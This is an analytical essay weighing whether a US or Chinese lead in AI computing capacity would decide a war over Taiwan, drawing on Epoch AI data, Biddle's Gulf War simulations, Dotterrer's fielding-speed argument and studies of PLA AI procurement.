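# Would an AI Computing Lead Give the United States or China a Military Advantage?

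## Computing power and its military uses

Artificial intelligence runs on computing capacity, or *compute*: the specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them. A country's compute lead is the amount by which its usable AI compute exceeds another's. The United States currently leads China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. Compute affects military power only through conversion, the series of steps that turns compute into models, models into tools that soldiers use, and those tools into military results.

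### Data centres, training and inference

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts a set of buildings as one AI data centre if they are near each other (usually within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The main hardware is the AI chip, a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia sells the H100, Google designs its own chips, and Huawei makes the Ascend series in China. Because these chips differ considerably in performance, analysts usually measure a mix of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

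Operators pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid cools the racks. The largest site by power, Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. Epoch AI credits it with 818,000 H100-equivalents, and credits the Colossus 2 site in Memphis with 1.11 million on only 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore has about 50% more computing power per megawatt, so electricity alone is a poor measure of a country's computing power.

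Data centres do two different jobs. One is training, which produces a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model gets something wrong. The first stage of training uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Developers usually put these chips in one place and connect them with very fast networks, because they all work on the same weights and must keep sharing results. Developers pay for this training once per model. They also use computing power for experiments and other work, which together account for most of their research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for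 a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Engineers quoted in Lockwood's *training vs inference* have pointed out that a single request needs fewer chips and weaker links between them than training does, because it only passes forward through the finished model, one or a few pieces of data at a time. But every request takes more computing power, so a headquarters where a thousand analysts question a model all day needs far more chips than one where ten do. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, use more compute on each question.

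Inference accounts for a growing share of AI computing. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the International Energy Agency as saying that AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively" from training to inference, while McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will pass training by 2030. The dates may differ partly because the first claim is about energy use and the second is about workload.

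Chips can be far from the user without causing a noticeable delay, at least for language models. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while the model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A staff officer in Japan could therefore get a draft plan from Texas without noticing the delay. But a drone that has to correct its course can't wait for an answer from another continent, and an enemy may jam the link. Such uses call for edge computing, which means running models on or near the ship, vehicle or drone that uses their output.

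Kaluderovic (2026), in *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, describes four layers of wartime compute: large data centres in safe countries, which train models and sift intelligence; protected data centres closer to the war; rugged servers with brigades and battalions; and chips inside the drones themselves. At the last layer, some Ukrainian interceptor drones carry a vision module that costs less than a smartphone. They lock onto a target and then cut their own radio link, so Russia has no link to jam. Even a million H100s at home would help these drones only through the models trained on them beforehand.

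### Why a good model does not require a large data centre

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, as most leading American companies do with their best models, or publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

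A simple count of chips doesn't distinguish between making a leading AI model and using a good one. To train a leading model from scratch, a developer needs a large data centre and hundreds of millions of dollars. An army using a good model that someone else has paid to train needs only the chips to run it. Because it runs the model itself, it doesn't have to send its questions to a foreign company that could read or refuse them.

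The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models, which are free to download, were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, puts the general lag at three months. These estimates cover different skills and dates, and good test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, but all the estimated gaps are much shorter than the years it takes to build a ship or train a staff. Chinese companies publish several of the strongest open-weight models.

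Distillation also narrows the gap. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student gains much of the teacher's skill without the developer having to repeat the work that produced it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the written-out reasoning of its model R1 to improve another model, V3. The fine-tuning cost about $10,000, not counting V3's initial training. When a company sells access to its best model, rivals can use the outputs to transfer some of its skill to their own models.

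The country with more chips can still have the newest model some months earlier, run many more copies of it, and give each copy more computing time. How much these advantages help in a war depends on the task.

### From chips to strategic results

Conversion runs through seven steps, and a country can lose its lead at any of them.

1. Chips and power. A country needs both, and needs to be able to count on them. Chips that arrive before the grid connection sit idle. A state that rents its compute abroad may find that the provider throttles or cuts access in a crisis, a risk that Phillips-Robins and colleagues raise for military and intelligence work in particular.
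2. Models. Developers turn compute into models, and the lead then leaks away through open weights, distillation and published research.
3. Software on military networks. An officer whose data sits on a classified network has no use for a chatbot on the public internet. Engineers have to install the model on that network, connect it to maps and intelligence reports, and test it. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software with which US forces combine intelligence, pick targets and plan strikes, is a product of this step. The US Defense Department has ordered its forces to bring in commercial models within thirty days of their public release, and Dotterrer argues that each week of delay is a week in which rivals get hold of the same capability.
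4. People who use it. Somebody has to fit the tool to the problem and know when its answer is wrong. The US Army trains officers for exactly this, but those in its AI Scholars programme have fared worse at promotion than the force at large, and some leave.
5. Weapons and sensors. Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result the kill chain. AI can shorten the links that consist of looking and deciding. It can't supply a missile that the factory hasn't built, or see a ship that no sensor has covered.
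6. Battlefield results. The enemy moves, hides, jams and shoots back, so a faster kill chain may or may not destroy more of what matters.
7. Strategic results. Destroyed targets have to add up to something a government wanted, such as a failed invasion or a settlement on its terms. The 2026 Iran war is the most direct recent evidence on this step.

Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI, according to *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick 2026). The case is a loose one, since making chips for export isn't the same as owning a large stock of compute, but it shows how early problems can arise in turning computing power into military capability. China's forces have to go through the same steps and can also fail at any of them. Military advantage depends on the gap that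 remains at the last step, which could be smaller than the gap in chips or could favour the other side.

### Four military uses

In a war game, players take the sides of an invented conflict and make decisions turn by turn, so that planners can see where a plan fails. AI models can replace human players, which would let a staff run a game thousands of times instead of a few. The computing involved is mainly inference, because each run queries a model that is already trained, though a developer may also train a specialist player by having it practise against itself.

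Planning and targeting cover drafting courses of action (detailed options that a commander can accept or reject) and searching imagery and signals for things to strike. Both rely mainly on inference, some of it run on devices in the field. Armed forces also train their own models to recognise tanks or ships, but this takes much less computing power than training a leading language model.

Cyber operations depend more on training. Models can already find previously unknown software flaws. If only the newest models can find the most valuable ones, the side that trains such a model first will have a capability the other can't get by downloading a model. After that, the computing power it has for inference limits how many systems it can search.

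Propagandists use AI models to write posts and articles, produce images and video, and keep up conversations under false names. These are all inference tasks. Generating text takes little computing power, because a model some way behind the best can write a passable post, but generating video takes more.

### The war that analysts have in mind

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses the term *intelligentized warfare* for war in which AI is built into sensing, command and weapons. In PLA writing, it follows two earlier stages, mechanization (engines and armour) and informatization (networks and precision weapons). The term describes an aim and is not evidence that Chinese units can already fight this way.

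Most analysts who imagine a war between the United States and China set it around Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. China might blockade the island or try to land an army across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest. The United States has never said for certain that it would fight. If it did, its forces would operate from bases in Japan, from Guam (more than 2,500 km from Taiwan) and from ships and aircraft. Most of their data centres would be on the far side of the Pacific, while China would be fighting close to home. Much would depend on finding and sinking ships, on missile stocks, and on whether communications kept working.

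The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that American AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. A war in Taiwan could therefore halt the supply of new chips. Each side might then have to fight largely with the chips it already had, and a lead in future deliveries would matter little.

The question is how differently a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would go if one side had a large lead in AI compute rather than equal compute, with each side's ships, missiles, troops and allies unchanged. No such war has been fought, so the evidence has to come from experiments, procurement records, simulated wars and real wars between other countries.

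A computing lead could give one side an advantage in speed, in battle, or in the outcome of the war. An advantage in speed means that it does the same work sooner, as when a staff drafts a strike plan in an hour instead of a day. An advantage in battle means that it destroys more, or loses less, than it otherwise would have. An advantage in the outcome means that the war ends closer to what its government wanted. In a war over Taiwan, that would depend on whether Beijing ended up controlling the island. Speed is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest evidence of the other two. A force that picks targets ten times faster but has a fixed number of missiles may run out of them sooner, and a force that wins the first week at sea may still face an enemy willing to fight for another year.

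## The case that a compute lead decides wars

Some officers, analysts and AI companies expect that a large enough computing lead would let one side act faster, win battles and win the war. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls compute the "single most important input to winning" both the AI race and the century, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

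Few of these people describe a particular war. Several write mainly about economies and markets, so the military case below combines arguments, some of which they made for other purposes.

### Computing as a military supply

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and now dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, made the most directly military argument in a May 2026 *Washington Post* op-ed, *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk*. He writes that future wars will require long-range precision weapons, advanced aircraft, satellites, missile defences and autonomous systems, plus the data infrastructure to connect, train and sustain them all. Nearly every military function depends on storing, moving and processing data, and in his view a country that can't do this will neither deter nor defeat an equally strong opponent.

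*Data Centers at Risk* (2025), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that the ability to send forces abroad once depended on "fuel and steel" and now depends on "megawatts and computational throughput".

Most of the examples come from the war with Iran. Ma reported in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (2026) that the United States and Israel struck thousands of targets in the opening days with help from Palantir's software. Deptula takes Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Middle East as proof that such buildings are now an extension of national power. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, recalled his alarm that the AI software might go down or refuse a request during the next fight.

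Deptula claims that a shortage of computing "could be catastrophic", which seems right for any force that has built its targeting around software. But it doesn't follow that "the nation with the best data infrastructure will possess a decisive advantage", as Deptula also claims. An armoured division loses without fuel, but having twice as much as it can burn gives it no advantage over a division with enough. Deptula thinks China could easily double its data-centre capacity by 2030 and still trail the United States. Both countries would then have a great deal of computing, and the fuel comparison gives no reason to expect the country with more to win.

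The best reply is that a military can keep using more computing, whereas extra fuel is no help once the tanks are full. A military staff with spare chips can search more images, try more plans and let its models reason for longer about each one. How much this helps depends on whether the extra computing keeps improving decisions. If the gains tail off early, a country with a tenth of the chips may get most of the benefit.

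### More copies, better models

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips, expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025 but thought this would matter less than people supposed. Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so a country short of chips can still concentrate them on a flagship model. A country with more chips can run its models more widely, try more approaches and support more leading companies.

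Heim describes running copies of an AI model as "virtual employees". The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ roughly ten times as many. That number equals the compute available for inference divided by the compute each copy needs, so the tenfold ratio holds only if both countries run equally efficient models and set aside the same share of their chips for inference. If China's model did the same work on half the compute, the ratio would fall to roughly five.

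The employees in Heim's commentary work on drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and they add to national power through economic growth. If they worked as intelligence analysts and staff officers instead, the same lead in numbers might not bring a proportional advantage, because ten times as many analysts won't find ten times as many ships in the same set of satellite photographs.

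Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, reached a similar view of total capacity in *Voltcraft*, a 2026 report on AI as industrial competition. In an August 2026 interview with the newsletter Faster, Please!, Fedasiuk granted that leading capabilities are spreading and that newer model designs need less computing to run, but said that using them at scale for "really disruptive stuff" still takes enormous numbers of chips. Fedasiuk estimates that the American system makes about twenty times as much compute as China's and expects that lead to narrow by 2028. *Voltcraft* is mainly about whose chips other countries will buy and install, so it supports the claim about scale better than any claim about combat.

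Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, adds that a compute lead can reinforce itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because a developer with more compute runs more experiments and so finds more algorithmic improvements, which get more out of every chip. The paper says the better models then help design their successors. Fedasiuk also thinks AI is speeding up AI research, though unevenly and with people still limiting the pace in many places.

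A compute lead compounds only if rivals can't quickly copy the advances it produces. Suppose extra compute lets American developers do in twelve months the research that takes Chinese developers eighteen. The American lead then grows by six months a year. But if Chinese developers can copy each advance within six months of its release, the lead in released models stays at about six months however fast the Americans work.

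Anthropic's two scenarios differ in whether Washington closes this leak. In the first, it stops chip smuggling, ends Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and disrupts distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China does not match those models until 2029 or 2030. American and allied defenders use that time to secure their networks, and the size of the lead deters aggression. In the second, the leaks continue and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces, and the PLA's hackers get further into American infrastructure.

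In the second scenario, China's models are slightly worse, yet the balance of power moves towards China because it uses them more effectively. Anthropic says that intelligence alone is not sufficient. Its position is roughly that better adoption could cancel a lead of a few months, but a lead of a year or two would be very hard to overcome.

The current US lead in AI models is relatively short. Anthropic puts it at "at least several months", much less than the US lead in chips, and attributes the difference to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells the kind of models that Chinese rivals distil.

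Anthropic's boldest claim is that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding traces the "weeks" to a discussion of Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become that short. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through spectacular new weapons. Ding allows that self-improving AI could spread faster, but points to a team of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had written, and an army has far more to reorganise.

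Anthropic and Ding may both be right, but about different military uses of AI. A tool that finds software flaws can run on its developer's own servers, so a government could use it within days. Better software for controlling drone swarms is of little use until somebody has built the drones, installed the software and trained the units that launch them.

### A short lead and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic version of the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, could run billions of automated researchers day and night and might make a century's progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce the results. Aschenbrenner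 thought the leading country could even destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

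If the century-in-a-decade estimate is right, each calendar year would bring ten years of progress, and a lead of two or three years would become one of 20 or 30. If AI only doubled the pace of weapons development, a two-year lead would amount to four years, which is an ordinary gap between modern armed forces. The military advantage therefore depends on how much AI speeds up development and on whether factories can keep up with the designs.

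Aschenbrenner argued that reaching superintelligence first would decide a war, and that a compute lead was one way to get there. His essay warned that China might well match American compute, because it builds power plants so quickly, and might steal the algorithms or the finished models.

Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, challenged this reading of the Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), long before anyone applied it to AI. He set out to explain why the coalition suffered fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its lopsided victory of 1967. Bombing can't fully explain this, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and at least 600 of them fought back. Better tanks can't fully explain it either, since US Marines, mostly in 1960s models without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And at the Army's training centre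 in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost to a highly practised opposing force that simulated Iraq's Soviet-designed ones.

Biddle argues that technology and skill each magnified the other's effect. In the Battle of 73 Easting, Iraq's Republican Guard had heaped sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps did not stop shells, and they were the only landmarks on a flat plain. Iraqi lookouts sent no warning, so many crews were probably out of their vehicles when the Americans arrived through a sandstorm. One American unit of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

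The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses had built a computer simulation of this battle that modelled each vehicle, so Biddle could rerun it and change one factor at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American side | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks, no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning only | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks only | about 2 |
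| As in 1991 | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks only | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Exposed tanks, no warning | 40 |
| Full technology, but a strung-out formation | Exposed tanks, no warning | more than 25 |

With the same American technology, American losses ranged from 2 vehicles to almost 50, depending on how well the Iraqis defended. Thermal sights can't detect a properly dug-in tank until the attacker is close, so the attacker loses its long-range advantage. Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies "without changing fundamentally the outcomes of wars between equally skilled armies".

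Daryl Press disagreed, arguing that technology alone, or skill alone, would have been enough for a rout. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts instead credited "situation awareness", the explanation closest to what advocates of military AI now promise. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers Press that the puzzle was a loss rate ten times lower than in earlier routs. Press had also called the newest American tank nearly invulnerable. But at Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks firing at point-blank range knocked out four tanks of that model while scoring only 4 to 11 hits. Better gunners would presumably have done much more damage.

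Biddle's work suggests that a war between the United States and China would probably be less one-sided than the 1991 Gulf War. Neither side could count on the other to leave its forces in the open without lookouts, and a technological lead would help much less against an enemy that avoided those mistakes. But the table also shows that the side with worse technology lost the battle almost as badly with one uncorrected mistake as with two. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and the United States hasn't fought an equal navy since 1945, so nobody knows how many mistakes either would make.

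People who believe a compute lead decides wars can also argue that AI may improve skill as well as weapons. Thermal sights didn't make soldiers better at digging in, but a model that checks a plan for missing lookouts, or runs a staff through a thousand simulated battles, might help an army remove its own errors and find the enemy's. If so, compute could widen the gap in skill that Biddle thought decisive, though soldiers in the field would still have to learn some of that skill themselves.

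The simulation covers one tank battle in a desert. A Taiwan war would depend much more on ships, aircraft and missiles, and ships can't dig in as tanks can. The simulation's numbers don't apply to such a war, though the relation between technology and error probably does.

### The Chinese version

Chinese planners also treat data and computing as matters of national power. Deptula cites a State Council plan to "build an infrastructure that supports large-scale data circulation and interconnectivity", which he reads as part of a strategic effort. Anthropic reports that PLA strategists see intelligentization as the way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually pass them. The PLA is already buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive cyber work.

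Both accounts come from Americans who want Washington to act, and they describe China's ambitions for data and AI in general without establishing how much weight Chinese officers give to the number of chips. Anthropic argues that the country ahead in AI can lock in its position, but the PLA strategists it describes see AI as a way for the weaker military to overtake the stronger one. That view would make little sense if they thought the present compute gap had already decided the outcome.

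Older PLA writing shows a similar faith in technology. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), PLA documents on the 1991 war mention the quality of personnel, but mainly conclude that the services need to fight jointly, as part of a technological "revolution in military affairs". The article cites Biddle and argues that the documents miss how much the difference in skill between the two sides mattered.

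Chinese specialists take particular American advances seriously. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Fedasiuk said that by mid-August the release of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had given China's cyber defenders a model around which to organise a similar sharing arrangement. This suggests that the leader may have little time to use an advantage, though it doesn't show that the two models were equally good.

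### What has to be true

A computing lead could be useful in a war over Taiwan without deciding it. To decide it, the lead would have to meet most of these conditions:

- The armed forces can use a large part of their country's compute, including on secret networks. Chips that serve only commercial customers don't count.
- The other side can't soon get equally useful models.
- Extra compute keeps improving war games, plans, cyber operations or propaganda after both sides have enough for the basic work.
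- Forces can field a new capability well before the enemy catches up.
- There are enough sensors, missiles, ships and trained people to act on faster or better decisions, and the enemy makes mistakes that they can exploit.
- The data centres, their power supply and their links to the forces keep working under attack.
- Success in battle changes what the enemy's government is willing to accept, even when that government has nuclear weapons and can choose to fight on.

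## The case that fielding, weapons and distance matter more

A computing lead can decide a war only if armed forces put the resulting AI into service, have weapons to act on its output, and stay connected to the computers that run it. Some officers and scholars think these conditions matter more than the lead. They accept that AI will change war and needs a lot of computing, but doubt that the country with more chips will necessarily gain more military benefit from them.

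### Fielding speed

In a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer starts from "idea fluidity", the ease with which new AI methods cross borders. Physicists have understood nuclear fission for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can deny others the enriched uranium needed to make one. AI is much harder to contain because developers publish detailed accounts of their methods, researchers move between countries, and chips are on sale in much of the world. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers modified it within weeks, and some of their versions ran on smaller machines.

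Dotterrer adds that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth as many chips could do in about two years what its rival does today. The rival would have advanced too by then, so the gap wouldn't close. But some military jobs have a natural limit, such as checking every satellite image that arrives in a day. Once both sides can do those jobs, a gap in chips stops mattering for them.

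Dotterrer argues that if nobody can keep an idea to themselves for long, the advantage goes to the force that fields it fastest. The lead that matters is then in the models soldiers use. It equals the head start at public release, plus the time the rival takes to field a model, minus the time one's own forces take. The fielding delays below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| US lead at release | US fielding delay | Chinese fielding delay | US position in fielded models |
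|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | 8 months ahead |
| 7 months | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month ahead |
| 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months ahead |

Dotterrer puts the lag between open-weight models and the best ones at three months. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models is closer to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028 has a lead of up to 24 months. A slow bureaucracy can waste all or nearly all of a three- or seven-month lead, but even a slow army would stay well ahead with a lead of two years.

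Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever can deploy them fast, get access to operational data and integrate them with command systems. That seems right for translating intercepted messages, where last year's model may do nearly as well as this year's. It's less obviously right for finding undiscovered software flaws, where being second may bring very little benefit.

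### Why adoption is hard

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to adopt a major military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

Military innovations differ in how much money and reorganisation they require. Nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers are both expensive, but a government can add nuclear weapons without rebuilding the rest of its armed forces, while carriers require new kinds of pilots, deck crews and admirals. Britain built the first carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make them their main striking force. In Horowitz's theory, innovations that need mostly money favour rich states, while those that need deep reorganisation spread slowly and favour forces that experiment and are less attached to their old idea of their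 purpose.

AI may resemble either nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, depending on the use. Training a leading model requires huge spending on chips but hardly changes the army that will use it. Putting the finished model into a fleet headquarters costs much less, but it changes who decides, what officers have to learn and which jobs still exist. People who expect compute to decide wars tend to treat AI like nuclear weapons, while Dotterrer treats it more like carriers.

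Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who disputes Anthropic's "weeks, not years", argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computers, bring most of their economic gains later, as ordinary firms in many industries learn to use them. In his account, those gains go to countries with a broad supply of engineers who can adapt the technology. The usual explanation of industrial revolutions is instead that a country rises by dominating a new industry first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical research, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, helped by its large number of mechanical engineers.

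Applied to an army, Ding's theory implies that the few hundred people who can train a leading model matter less than the thousands who can adapt one for a repair depot or an intelligence cell. But extending the theory from economies to armies is an analogy, and it is imperfect because an army that adopts too slowly may not find out until it fights, whereas a slow firm goes bankrupt.

Even if adoption decides the contest, it is unclear which country would win. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn, a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who thinks China's institutions are designed to move technology quickly from companies into military use. Ding, however, has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. The United States may also be slow to adopt AI. The Cipher Brief reports that Stanford University's AI Index ranks it 24th in the world for AI adoption,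 at 28%, although that figure describes the civilian economy.

### Missiles, ships and bases

Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023) that American industry was not ready to supply a long war with China, because missile stocks were too small and would take too long to replace. Jones was writing about industry rather than AI, but a missile shortage would also limit the benefit of faster planning, since a plan to sink ships can't be carried out without weapons.

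Suppose a force has 200 anti-ship missiles and needs ten to sink a ship, so it can sink 20 ships. If new software finds 100 targets where the old software found 40, the force can still sink only 20, though it may choose more valuable ones. But if the software also times and routes attacks so well that five missiles are enough to sink a ship, the force can sink 40. Planning that uses fewer missiles per ship can therefore partly make up for a missile shortage, which faster planning alone can't do.

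Bases and ships impose similar limits. A model can plan where each aircraft should refuel, but it can't repair a cratered runway during an attack or shorten the flight from Guam to Taiwan. Building a destroyer also takes longer than training a model.

AI may still help with supply. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. They found reports that PLA units in several regions were using AI to manage logistics information. If this works, they think, the PLA could move more supplies with fewer people, and foreign planners may have to revise their estimates of how fast it can mobilise. That would be a military gain from AI, but it would depend at least as much on warehouses, vehicles and good records as on a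 large stock of advanced chips.

### Computing under attack

Kaluderovic, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, accepts that computing will shape the next phase of the war in Ukraine but argues that victory will depend on computing that keeps working while the enemy jams radio links and attacks power stations, and "will not hinge on who possesses the most servers in aggregate". In an imagined battle near Kharkiv, Ukraine launches 800 drones, and Russian jamming cuts their connection to Western data centres after eighteen minutes. The drones keep flying, but many head for positions that the guns have already left. Kaluderovic thinks that Western computing is far more advanced than Russia's, and that Russia has accepted worse performance in return for systems that are harder to cut off.

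Kaluderovic warns the United States that a data centre in Virginia can't direct a drone swarm in the Indo-Pacific at machine speed. Distance matters much less for headquarters work, but a cut cable or jammed satellite link would affect both. By this argument, distant computing loses the most value for weapons already in the air and the least for plans finished before the war.

According to The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so forces can't build them into weapons or field equipment. The US Army announced Project ARIA in March 2026 partly to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the effort is still at an early stage.

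### China's path from company to unit

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies more closely, so that the PLA can draw on commercial technology and more companies compete for its contracts. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. Chinese officials now use the phrase less often in public but have kept its aims.

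China's effort to bring civilian companies into military work seems to be partly working. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions.

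State firms still won larger contracts on average, at about $747,000 against $170,000 for the newer kind of supplier. The published contract values total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The data exclude classified contracts, so they cover only part of the market, and perhaps not the most important part.

The PLA also buys quickly. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products and found that many gave companies only three to six months to deliver. They take the small budgets as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. But many of the requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the young companies that military-civil fusion is meant to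 bring in.

These records support part of Vaughn's case by showing that commercial firms get contracts and that the deadlines are short. As Probasco and colleagues acknowledge, the records don't show that the prototypes worked or that units adopted them. If a prototype takes three months to build but then waits three years for approval, the process is no faster than an ordinary weapons programme.

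### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese specialists are less confident about the later steps. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of the experts who wrote those 59 articles thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Experts at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

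They worried a good deal about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy explained that sailors still recorded some military data on paper and that the navy seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems, and data from exercises may prepare a model for the wrong kind of battle. Other authors doubted the quality of Chinese sensors, including whether they could tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, which would matter a great deal around Taiwan. They also described fragile data links, incompatible standards and poor methods for testing autonomous weapons.

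Several of these problems would remain even with more chips. Developers can use more computing to generate synthetic data and clean up some noisy signals, but they can't use it to learn how an American crew would behave under fire if nobody has seen one under fire.

Bresnick acknowledges that these articles are limited evidence. Some authors had no access to secret programmes, and those who did probably couldn't write about them. Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they are bound to sound gloomier than Chinese military writing as a whole. Most came out before ChatGPT. Censorship might have removed harsher criticism, and lobbying for money might have encouraged some of the complaints.

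The newer articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed describe many of the same problems. PLA researchers still complain of scarce battlefield data and want commanders to understand AI's limits better. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion, and no concrete applications, of using AI to speed up battle decisions or coordinate many unmanned systems. Their search ended in July 2025 and covered only public writing, so the PLA may have fielded such applications since then or kept existing ones secret.

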